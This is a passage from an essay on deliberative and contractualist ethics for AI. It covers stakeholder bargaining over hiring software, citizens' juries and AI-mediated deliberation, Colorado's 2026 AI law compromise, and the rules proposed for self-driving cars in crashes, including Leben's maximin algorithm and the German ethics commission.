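The tests come from the German philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that the kind of claim a person makes determines the kind of reason she must give. A manager who says unbroken careers suit her firm's culture needs to convince only people who share that culture. If she says the screening is fair to everyone, she must give a reason that the rejected parents could also accept.

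Schormair turned to Forst because critics had accused deliberative theories of business ethics of aiming too much at consensus and naively disregarding differences in power. Forst's tests require sufficient justification, which is easier to reach than consensus, but they also introduce a moral standard that order ethics lacks. A rule that benefits every party can still fail the test of reciprocity, for instance if it lets employers demand detailed personal data from applicants while refusing to disclose anything about their own methods. If Häußermann and Lütge adopt the steps without the tests, a strong party can easily pass off a bargain as a deliberation. But mutual advantage is no longer their only standard if they adopt the tests as well.

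### Public reason and the right to appeal

Philosophers who start from the same disagreement have proposed other ways to justify an algorithm's decisions. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Binns expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about both the evidence behind an algorithmic decision and its morality. He argues that organisations owe the people they make decisions about a justification in terms of public reason, which roughly means appealing to principles that everyone can be expected to share rather than to contested views that some could reasonably reject.

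Suppose a chain tells a mother that it rejected her job application because her career gap predicts an early resignation. On Binns's approach, she can ask whether the evidence supports this prediction and whether it is acceptable to judge her by what other parents did. The company can prepare its answer before any economic community has met. The decision can be justified even if the mother doesn't gain from it, so public reason suits decisions that create losers better than mutual advantage does. However, people who disagree about fairness may also disagree about which principles everyone shares, and someone other than the company has to check its answer.

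Pak-Hang Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) comes closer to setting out a procedure. Wong adopts four conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for decisions about how to allocate limited health care. The organisation must publish its decision and the reasons for it. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people consider relevant. People must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised, and someone must enforce the other three conditions.

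A decision can meet all four conditions even if some people opposed it and were left worse off by it. Wong's procedure is therefore less demanding than Häußermann and Lütge's, which requires everyone's consent, and it can produce a decision where theirs would not. Wong also says more about what people can do once a rule is in force. The right to appeal would be a useful addition to deliberative order ethics, because parties who agree on a rule without validated data will sometimes misjudge its drawbacks.

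### Who takes part, and what counts as consent

As of 2026, nobody appears to have tried deliberative order ethics on a real AI system, and there is no sign of a revised version. There also seems to be no detailed published criticism of the procedure, perhaps because it has not been tried. For now, it can be judged only as a written proposal, and the largest gaps in that proposal concern the participants.

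Häußermann and Lütge leave open how to choose the stakeholders, although the choice is likely to affect the resulting rule. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, found that public, expert and private actors set different priorities among ethical principles, and that these differences shape the outcome of the debate. For example, six vendors and one anti-discrimination group would probably write a different rule than if the numbers were reversed.

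Employers and vendors have associations that can send a delegate, but rejected applicants do not, partly because each of them hopes to be hired soon. An anti-discrimination group could speak for them, but it may know little about applicants whose complaints are not about discrimination. It is also unclear who would have authorised the group to accept a rule on rejected applicants' behalf.

What counts as consent is also an open question. If every participant has to agree, each additional one makes agreement less likely. Suppose each representative has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed rule, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 members of a group accept it is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28%. With 24 members, it falls to 8%. Deliberation can improve these odds because participants can amend the proposal to meet objections. But the more thoroughly the organisers include everyone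 with a stake, the more amendments the proposal will need, and a vendor whose product would do badly in an audit may refuse any version that requires one.

Weaker kinds of consent avoid the veto but give a rule less justification. If a majority is enough, the rule will bind some people who gain nothing from it. The organisers could also infer consent from behaviour, so that anyone who applies for a job counts as accepting the screening. But an applicant who needs work and finds that every chain uses the same software has hardly agreed to it by applying.

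Participants with equal votes may still be unequally informed. Vendors know how often their software rejects parents and what an audit would cost. If they say an audit would cost €5 per application when it would cost 50 cents, the applicants may settle for a weaker rule because they believe nothing better is affordable. Davies and colleagues found this problem in rules that rely on facts only one side knows. An independent expert could check the figures, but only if the vendors let her see them. The facilitator that Schormair and Gilbert call for can make sure that everybody gets to speak, but she cannot make them tell the truth, and she will find it harder to press the employers if they are paying her.

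Time also favours the employers. They keep using the software while the talks continue, whereas an applicant may need a job this month.

### Principles the parties did not choose

Häußermann and Lütge reject using overarching principles to settle conflicts. Yet they rely on mutual advantage, equal standing for all values, and constitutional basic rights, none of which the recruiting community chooses.

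Mutual advantage is the easiest to defend, since each party judges its gains by its own values. But it is not neutral, because someone who thinks employers should stop discriminating even at a loss would reject a requirement that every rule benefit employers.

Giving all values equal standing is also a moral commitment, and sometimes an uncomfortable one. If a manager values having a workforce of people like himself, the community has to weigh this wish against the applicants' interest in equal treatment. Basic rights would presumably rule it out. But they would then limit what the community can agree to, as hypernorms do for Donaldson and Dunfee, and Lütge and colleagues objected to hypernorms because they do not depend on anyone's consent.

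A defender could answer with Buchanan's distinction between constitutional and post-constitutional rules. If citizens have already agreed on a constitution, at least in theory, then basic rights come from that earlier and more general contract, and the recruiting community only makes rules within the limits it sets. This works reasonably well inside one country. But a vendor that sells the same software in Germany, India and the United States faces three constitutions, and the applicants do not all have the same rights. Somebody would have to decide which rights apply before the community could deliberate.

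It might be better to admit that the procedure rests on a few principles and argue that people with very different values can share them. That claim is smaller and more believable than the claim that the procedure needs no principles.

### Applicants who gain nothing

Rejected applicants are the hardest case for the proposal. If 1,000 people apply for 20 jobs, 980 will not get one under any rule. The invented figures below show what might happen if vendors stopped marking people down for career gaps.

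| | Applicants | Hired without the rule | Hired under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 4 (2%) |
| Without a career gap | 800 | 19 (2.4%) | 16 (2%) |

Under the rule, three people without a gap miss out on a job they would otherwise have got. None of the 800 knows whether they will be among the three, but all know that the rule lowers their chances. Someone who sends out 80 such applications can expect 1.9 offers without the rule and 1.6 with it. She can refuse the rule on the test of mutual advantage, unless prompt replies and its other benefits are worth more to her than 0.3 of an offer.

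An order ethicist would ask her to judge the rule over her whole life. She may have children later, or fall ill, and then she will be glad that gaps in her career don't count. This is a good answer to a woman of 25, but a poor one to a man of 60 who is looking for his last job after an unbroken career. It also gives no reason to accept the rule to an applicant whose qualifications are so weak that no version of the software would select her. She gets only a prompt rejection with a reason, and she may not consider even that an advantage if she can do nothing about the reason.

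The parents' gain is also less secure than the table suggests. The mutual advantage test compares a rule with having no rule, and by the time stakeholders deliberate, the chains are already using the software. Suppose human recruiters used to hire three people with gaps in each round, and with the software the chains hire one. A compromise that raised the number to two would pass the test, although parents would be worse off than before the chains installed the software. Employers can therefore get a better deal by automating first and deliberating afterwards.

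The community could relax the test and require only that applicants gain on average. Since the number of jobs stays the same, the average gain would come mostly from replies, reasons and less guesswork, but that might be enough to pass. The man of 60 would then bear a loss because other people's gains outweigh it, and requiring each person's consent was supposed to rule out that kind of reasoning.

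Contractualism in the strict sense offers him a better answer. Scanlon would ask whether he could reasonably reject the rule. He would struggle to, because his better chances came from software that marked parents down, and parents have a stronger complaint against keeping the software than he has against losing it. The community can therefore justify the rule to him even though it leaves him worse off. Häußermann and Lütge could give this answer only if they stopped requiring that everyone gain.

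## What happens when people deliberate about AI

No economic community has yet met to write rules for AI, but people have deliberated about AI in other settings, and some of what happened is relevant to Häußermann and Lütge's procedure. The procedure requires deliberation to reveal drawbacks that nobody had considered, change people's views for good reasons, and end in a rule that every side accepts.

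Most of the evidence comes from citizens chosen to resemble the general public. They have no product to sell and usually no claim to pursue, so they lose nothing by changing their minds. Deliberative order ethics would bring together vendors, employers and applicants, who all have something to lose. The best recent evidence on such meetings comes from Colorado, where business and consumer groups bargained for two years over AI in hiring, loans and housing.

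### Two juries in England

A citizens' jury asks a small group of people to spend several days with expert witnesses and then give a reasoned answer to a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries of 18 people that met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

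The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They selected 36 who roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and whose views on automated decisions resembled those in a national survey. They turned away anyone with expert knowledge or a special interest in the topic. This rule makes sense for a jury, but it would exclude almost every member of an economic community.

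Jurors compared three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but a person could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as the expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave almost no explanation. The jurors considered using these systems to diagnose strokes, match donated kidneys to patients, select job applicants, and judge whether offenders would reoffend. After discussing each case, they voted in secret.

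| Use | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation because an accurate decision could save a life. Someone in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order the balls came up in. In criminal justice, jurors worried about the long-term effects of a wrong decision and doubted that software could handle such a complicated judgement without a human.

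Recruitment is the most instructive case for deliberative order ethics. Jurors cared little about accuracy in recruitment because they didn't think a job necessarily has one best candidate, and they expected greater accuracy to help the recruitment company's reputation more than the applicants. But an explanation would help a rejected applicant do better next time. An error rate does not capture this benefit, since an applicant can learn from an explanation even when the rejection was correct. The jurors also noticed that the transplant system gives kidneys only to people who are well enough, so there is little data on sicker patients who might still benefit.

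The juries did less well at producing agreement. None of the four votes was unanimous, so none would have produced a decision if every juror had held a veto. The two juries also differed from each other on recruitment, although they had heard the same presentations. Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B.

The contrast between medicine and the other fields also calls for caution. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases the witnesses were people who would use the system, such as recruitment agency staff, and nobody spoke as a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. They also chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, not to match real products, and they point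 out that a simple system is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. Participants voted on the systems only after the discussions, so the votes cannot show whether anybody changed their mind.

### Changing views, and for what reasons

To find out whether discussion changes minds, researchers have to ask people the same questions before and after. They also need a comparison group that answers twice without deliberating, because people can change their answers without any discussion, as they did with the repeated kidney questions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two such forums, held online on Stanford University's deliberation platform in collaboration with Meta. The second, in 2023, was about policies for generative AI and had 1,529 participants.

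Polling firms recruited the participants, and the organisers randomly assigned them either to deliberate or only to fill in the surveys. Those who deliberated read balanced briefings, met in small groups with an automated moderator that limited each speaking turn to 45 seconds, and asked experts questions. Everyone rated 44 statements about policy from 0 to 10 before and after the deliberation.

Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure whether people had changed places relative to one another. Suppose three people answer 2, 5 and 8. If they later answer 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept their order, which could happen if everybody drifted towards the middle. If they later answer 5, 4 and 6, the spread of opinion is the same as in the first case, but the first two people have swapped places. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number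 that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 in the first case and (2 − 1)/3, or one third, in the second.

On 93% of the questions in the 2023 forum, τ was lower among people who deliberated than among those who did not, so deliberation led people to reconsider beyond the usual inconsistency in their answers. People who only answered surveys tended to converge, whereas those who deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others. A recruiting community could therefore deliberate in good faith and end up further from agreeing on a rule than when it began.

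It is harder to establish whether people reconsidered for good reasons. Goyal and colleagues studied this question in an earlier event, where 617 participants from American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements on how far they supported a proposal, how well the speaker justified them and whether they added new information. Groups tended to move towards the positions their members had defended aloud, and more so when the speakers justified them better. New information made no comparable difference.

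This is what a defender of deliberation would hope to see, but the evidence is observational, and the researchers say it does not establish causes. "Justification" here also includes examples and anecdotes, so a manager's story about one disastrous employee could count as a well-justified statement, though it would be a poor reason to mark down everyone with a career gap.

### Software that drafts the agreement

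People whose views have moved closer together still need a text they can all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system of language models to write such a text. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

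The experiments had 5,734 participants from the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected the drafts with the most predicted support. The participants ranked these drafts, criticised the winner in private, and then ranked revised versions. The machine combines the two approaches to agreement by using predicted preferences and a voting rule to help people deliberate.

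Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of an issue minus the share on the other. A group divided three to two scores 20 points, and one divided four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, as it would if one person joined the majority in one group out of five. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

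In a separate test, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change. Drafting a group statement seems to matter more than whether software or a person drafts it, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement was the more popular one.

People in the minority had some influence on the text. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 after the criticisms. Yet participants' own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the divided rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Social pressure is a less likely explanation for this because people wrote in private, and those who saw more statements that leaned towards the majority were no more likely to join it. However, this doesn't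 prove that better arguments persuaded them.

The participants also agreed to less than a contract would require. Tessler and colleagues note that someone may endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly. That may be enough for a discussion of the voting age, but an engineer cannot build recruiting software from a statement that some members want an annual audit and others do not. The machine also does not check facts, so a vendor's inflated figure for the cost of an audit could end up in the draft.

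*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who write to a machine in private miss the chance to build relationships. Strangers who meet once lose little by this, but employers and unions may lose more because they will face each other again when a rule needs changing.

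### Bargaining in Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, including in hiring. Developers were to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the risks of their systems and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). Technology companies objected, and the state repeatedly postponed the law. Business groups and consumer advocates failed to agree on changes in the regular legislative session of 2025 and again that August, according to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

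Governor Jared Polis then appointed a working group from technology, business, labour and the legal profession, which announced a unanimous agreement in March 2026. The legislature turned this into a bill and passed it in under two weeks, with one vote against in the Senate and at most seven in the House. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Polis signed it on 14 May, and it is to take effect in January 2027.

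The compromise relies mainly on notice and appeal. Employers must tell applicants when software is helping to make the decision. Rejected applicants can ask what part it played, correct wrong data and request human review of the result, according to Colorado Politics' *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado* (2026). Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about known limitations and the kinds of training data used.

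This is close to what deliberative order ethics describes. Organised interests accepted a common rule for competing firms and changed the options along the way, whereas the English jurors could not change the three systems they were given. But the groups had already failed to agree twice, so talking alone was not enough. A deadline probably helped. Without a deal, businesses faced the stricter law from the end of June, and consumer advocates had good reason to fear another postponement. Each side could therefore gain by settling, even if no one had persuaded it.

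The bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said that "everybody lost and everybody won". Whether the result counts as mutual advantage depends on the starting point. Applicants gain a notice and an appeal compared with having no law, but they lose protection compared with the 2024 law, which was enacted but never in force.

The two sides also had different ways to apply pressure. In February 2026 the software company Palantir announced that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, which added to lawmakers' worries about losing businesses. After the working group had finished, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state. While the legislature was preparing to vote, a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law with the consent of both parties to the suit. Rejected applicants could not threaten to move a business out of the state, and they depended on unions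 and consumer groups to bargain for them. Schormair and Gilbert consider an independent facilitator a prerequisite, but the go-between for the two camps was a partner in an investment firm and hardly independent.

The agreement may not last, either. The Colorado Technology Association had voted to go ahead on the basis of "targeted revisions", according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). An alliance of labour and consumer groups called the final bill a good first step. Both groups consented to one stage of a continuing negotiation, which is perhaps all that real stakeholders ever consent to. The law is not yet in force, so nobody knows how well companies will comply.

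People agree more easily when the text is more general. The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI grew out of workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts, officials and industry representatives. Its ten principles include privacy, equity and well-being. Algora Lab's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to such workshops, explains that the principles have no fixed ranking and that people may weigh them differently depending on the circumstances. So an employer and a rejected applicant could both sign the declaration and still disagree about every trade-off in the hiring software.

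### Participation as cover

Critics of public participation in AI warn that organisations can use it to justify decisions they have already made. A company might buy screening software, invite applicants to discuss it, improve the wording of its rejection letters, and announce that applicants had helped to design the system. The applicants would have given up their time and made the software harder to criticise, but would never have had the power to stop the company from using it.

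Something similar can happen without any bad intentions. The English jurors could vote only for one of three automated systems, not for leaving the decision to a person. One juror wrote that AI could not discern something as abstract as the potential to reoffend, but anyone who read only the totals would see 36 votes for automation. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* examines this problem in citizens' juries on AI, where the method shapes what people can discuss and decide.

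Defenders reply that good procedures can prevent this. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) turns criteria from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, into a checklist and tries it on an Australian jury about AI in healthcare. Under the checklist, organisers should frame the question neutrally, publish who is paying, and make clear how they will use the recommendations. The people with power over the decision should commit to responding or acting.

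The English juries had some of these safeguards. Three independent people checked the materials for bias, and one sponsor, the Information Commissioner's Office (the British regulator for information rights), could use the answers. Van der Veer and colleagues report that the findings informed the regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context in which they use a system, which is consistent with the juries, where jurors gave different answers for hospitals and courts.

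A promise to respond can be very weak, however. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI among the topics, and that the Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. It would be hard to show that anyone had broken that promise. A better one would set a date by which officials must accept each recommendation or publicly explain why they reject it.

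Checklists for juries are also of limited use to an economic community. Frost and colleagues want to minimise the influence of people with a vested interest in the outcome, but in deliberative order ethics those people are the participants. An applicants' group would have to rely on its veto instead, which would protect it much better if employers had to suspend the software until the parties agreed.

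### Is it worth the trouble?

Another objection is that democratising AI is costly, and redundant because legislatures, regulators and courts already decide on the public's behalf. The organisers of the English juries paid their 36 jurors £525 each, including expenses, or £18,900 in total for advice on four uses of AI. That total excludes the cost of staff, witnesses and rooms.

Participation also takes time, which some people can spare more easily than others. For a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people answered a survey and 177 of them, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a university-level education and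 less likely to be on the political right. A weighted draw corrected part of the imbalance among the 40 who took part, but very few of them were unemployed and most came from households with enough money. They wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans, and most of these would need a government to act on them.

One reply is that existing institutions sometimes fail without help. Colorado's legislature passed a law but was unwilling to put it into force before the affected groups had agreed on a replacement. The groups also needed the legislature, which set the deadline and can bind companies that took no part in the talks. Participation was not redundant there, though it would probably have achieved little by itself.

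A cheaper method, such as a survey, might also have produced the same answer. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, survey participants read short definitions and used a slider to choose between accuracy and explanation. They put accuracy first without the five days of deliberation that the jurors had. For stroke diagnosis, where 31 of 36 jurors agreed, a regulator could reasonably have relied on a survey. The recruitment vote was much closer, and the jurors' reasons are more useful than the vote count. A regulator who knows that applicants want an explanation so that they can improve would write a different rule from one who knows only that 20 jurors chose system B. She might require employers to name the qualification an applicant lacked, but let them use any system.

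## Self-driving cars: surveys, a veil of ignorance and an ethics commission

People have tried at least three ways to settle how a self-driving car should distribute a risk it cannot avoid. Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online survey, made about 40 million choices about whom a car with failed brakes should spare, and researchers have averaged such answers into a rule. The philosopher Derek Leben instead derives a rule from what people would choose if they did not know which person in the crash they would be. Germany's transport minister gave the problem to an appointed commission.

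### Do crash dilemmas matter?

Some philosophers doubt that a car will ever face such a choice. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a dilemma is unlikely to arise if a car is moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision, and that a faster car would probably have too little control to act on its decision. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that a dilemma can be instructive even if no car ever meets it, just as physicists learn about real gases from the ideal gas law although no gas is ideal.

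In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, and the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. If the amount of harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this is too much to demand, so something else must count as well, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

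Critics also object that real crashes involve probabilities, whereas the outcomes in a dilemma are certain. Keeling answers that engineers must decide what is valuable before they can calculate expected value, and that dilemmas help them decide. Dilemmas help much less with how much weight to give each consideration, which is what a programmer needs to know.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

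Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, offers a complete rule that works with probabilities. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under every available manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. Leben defends this as the choice self-interested people would make behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Like Rawls, he assumes they would use maximin.

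Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) applies the rule to a car with one passenger when four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes, it still hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of survival, while the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has a 99% chance. The lowest chance of survival is 5% if the car brakes and 1% if it swerves, so under the rule it brakes. On average, about 1.2 of the five people would survive, compared with almost 4 if the car swerved.

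If the passenger had a 5% chance of surviving a crash into the wall and each pedestrian had a 1% chance of surviving being hit, the rule would make the car swerve. Whether one person or four take the impact would therefore depend on a difference of four percentage points. A car probably could not estimate anyone's survival that precisely in the moment before a crash.

Leben adds a procedure for ties. If two manoeuvres have the same lowest chance of survival, the car compares the next-lowest, and if those are equal too, it chooses at random. Philosophers call this extension of maximin "leximin", and they usually apply it one position at a time. Suppose that anyone the car hits or drives into the wall has exactly a 5% chance of survival. The lowest chance is then 5% either way, but the second-lowest is 5% under braking and 99% under swerving, so the car swerves and protects the four. If the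 lowest chances differed even slightly, the car would choose the manoeuvre with the higher one, however many people it put at risk.

An invented case with three people shows how much the rule can cost.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 1.90 |
| Manoeuvre 2 | 11% | 12% | 12% | 0.35 |

Maximin selects manoeuvre 2 because its lowest survival chance is 11%, compared with 10% under manoeuvre 1. Person 1's chance of survival rises by one percentage point, while those of persons 2 and 3 fall by 78 points each. If the three chances are independent, all three people die about 69% of the time under manoeuvre 2 and less than 1% of the time under manoeuvre 1.

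Keeling defends the use of such dilemmas but rejects Leben's answer to them. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the three people would have a 63% chance of surviving manoeuvre 1 and a 12% chance of surviving manoeuvre 2, so it is difficult to see why she would choose the second. Rawls blocks this calculation by denying the parties any estimate of their odds. This restriction is easier to accept when people are choosing the basic institutions of a society than when three people are about to crash.

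Keeling's argument relies on a standard assumption of decision theory, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C would accept some small enough risk of C to get A rather than B. People accept such risks whenever they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. Maximin rules them out. Suppose one policy gives one person a 10% chance of survival and a million others a 90% chance, while another gives everyone an 11% chance. Maximin favours the second policy, and would do so even with a billion others.

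He also notes a difference between the two veils. Rawls used his to distribute primary goods, such as rights and income, which people want whatever their other goals. Survival may be a primary good, but a chance of survival is only a gamble on getting one. Rawls recommended caution partly because it guarantees people a tolerable minimum, which an 11% chance of survival does not.

Scanlon's contractualism does not obviously help Leben either. Person 1 is one percentage point worse off under manoeuvre 1 than under manoeuvre 2, but the other two are 78 points worse off under manoeuvre 2. They seem to have better grounds for rejecting manoeuvre 2 than he has for rejecting manoeuvre 1, even though he is the worst off.

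According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben accepts that his rule can be counterintuitive but replies that so is any moral rule that people follow consistently. He also suggests that the results look less strange to someone who takes the veil seriously and reasons without knowing who she will be. Another objection is that the rule rewards people for being vulnerable, since a cyclist without a helmet is less likely to survive and so has a stronger claim to the car's protection. Leben answers that these crashes are rare and that a helmet protects the cyclist in all other crashes. *Ethics for Robots* still derives maximin from Rawls, but Leben does not appear to have answered Keeling directly.

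The rule also has the awkward consequence that it can favor the old over the young. A blow that a woman of 20 would probably survive may kill a woman of 80, so a car that estimated their chances of survival accurately would tend to protect the older woman. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young, and the German commission forbids favoring either group.

### Fourteen people and twenty rules

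*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules that Germany's ethics commission on self-driving cars drew up in less than a year. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. The other members included three lawyers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the country's largest motoring club, the head of the federation of consumer organisations and an auxiliary bishop. Lütge, a professor of business ethics, was also a member. The commission held five plenary meetings, heard outside experts and tried out experimental cars.

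The commission resembles an economic community in some respects, since carmakers and a consumer representative had to agree on rules for the whole industry. But the minister appointed nobody from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. Most members were also experts, so their agreement cannot count as the consent of the groups they came from.

The commission began by requiring that regulators license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Lütge repeats this condition in *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a press release from his university, TUM, and expects developers to meet it in the near future. The commission also wants manufacturers to prevent dilemmas by designing cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

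The commission agrees with the Moral Machine's respondents on some points about unavoidable accidents and contradicts them on others.

| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Preferred to spare people | Save people, even at the cost of animals |
| More people or fewer | Preferred to spare more | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but nobody may offset victims against one another |
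| Young or old, women or men, fit or unfit | Favoured the young, women and athletes | No distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Slightly favoured pedestrians | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |

The commission might accept a manufacturer programming its cars to brake early near schools, which reduces injuries and lowers the risk to everyone who uses the road. It clearly forbids programming them to swerve onto the pavement whenever doing so would kill one person instead of five, because this reduces deaths by sacrificing somebody who had nothing to do with the danger.

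It is much less clear what a car should do if all six people are on the road and equally involved. An instruction to hit the smaller group is general programming to reduce injuries, but it also looks like offsetting one victim against others. The commission says that nobody can program decisions between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Under criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find her not culpable after considering her situation. A programmer decides years in advance without knowing the situation, so the commission thinks she cannot copy the court's judgement into software.

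This is a good reason for humility, but it does not settle what the manufacturer should install. A car with no instruction for the case will still act, probably by braking in its lane and hitting whoever is there. The commission would like an independent public agency to collect lessons from real accidents. Such an agency could improve the rules over time, but only after accidents had happened.

On 23 August 2017, two months after the report, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

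### What the survey was for

If a government must not distinguish between people by age, it must not do so even if 95% of the public wants it to. The commission's prohibition therefore challenges any plan to program self-driving cars to follow the Moral Machine's results.

Rahwan gave the survey a more modest purpose in 2017. He wrote that its findings could help regulators and carmakers understand psychological barriers to the wide adoption of self-driving cars, and could help researchers spot moral hazards that arise because road users have different incentives. For example, if people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers but refuse to buy one, a regulator who requires such cars may keep human drivers on the road longer and increase deaths. She needs to know this even if she thinks the buyers are wrong. Awad and colleagues likewise did not want policymakers to treat the results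 as decisive.

This answers the charge that the researchers wanted a popular vote on whom to kill, but some of the worry remains. Rahwan also presents the survey as a way to articulate society's values so that engineers can design for them, and he co-wrote the proposal for a car that chooses by averaging the preferences of 1.3 million voters. It was therefore not unreasonable to read the data as draft instructions for the car.

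His framework could accommodate the German rules if people treated them as fundamental rights that an algorithm must respect. Citizens would first rule out distinctions by age or sex, then express their preferences about the remaining choices, such as how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. About half of the survey's dilemmas were designed around sex, age, fitness or social status, so the survey would have been more useful for this purpose without the forbidden distinctions.

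Someone still has to justify the prohibition to people who disagree with it. Himmelreich considers the programming of cars a political problem that calls for a compromise between people with different values. Keeling objects that a compromise can be immoral, and that accepting it does not remove the moral reasons to reject it. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, look for a middle position, in which the justification starts from moral commitments all reasonable citizens already share and works them into a coherent system.

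On this view, a government could not impose Leben's algorithm just because Rawls's theory supports it. Brändle and Schmidt group Leben's proposal with others that often rest on a particular moral doctrine, which other reasonable people may reject. The ban on distinguishing by age has a better chance of being justified, at least in Germany, because religious believers, utilitarians and Kantians can all support equal standing before the law for their own reasons. However, Brändle and Schmidt expect some societies to share more commitments than others. In a country where nearly everyone gives children priority, a defender of the ban would have to show that this priority conflicts with some deeper shared commitment.

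### From who dies to who bears the risk

Cars distribute risk even in ordinary driving. Suppose that a car which passes cyclists closely hits three of every million it passes, while one that leaves more room hits one in a million but puts its passengers at greater risk by spending longer in the opposite lane. If a country's cars pass cyclists 50 million times a year, the first policy leads to 150 collisions with cyclists and the second to 50. The choice of distance affects how many cyclists get hurt, even though no driver in this example faces a dilemma.

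The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by an independent expert group, makes 20 recommendations. It treats dilemmas as a minor part of the problem and an extreme case of risk management. The group wants shared ethical principles for managing risk, and similar levels of protection for vulnerable road users and others. Its members included Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked with Rahwan on the Moral Machine, which asked millions of people about dilemmas.

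Managing risk sometimes conflicts with traffic law. The expert group considered whether automated cars might break a traffic rule for safety. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examined what this would require, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. Mounting an empty pavement to avoid a collision seems sensible, but a pedestrian may reasonably want to know beforehand when a car is allowed to do it, so Reed and colleagues discuss transparency as well as safety.

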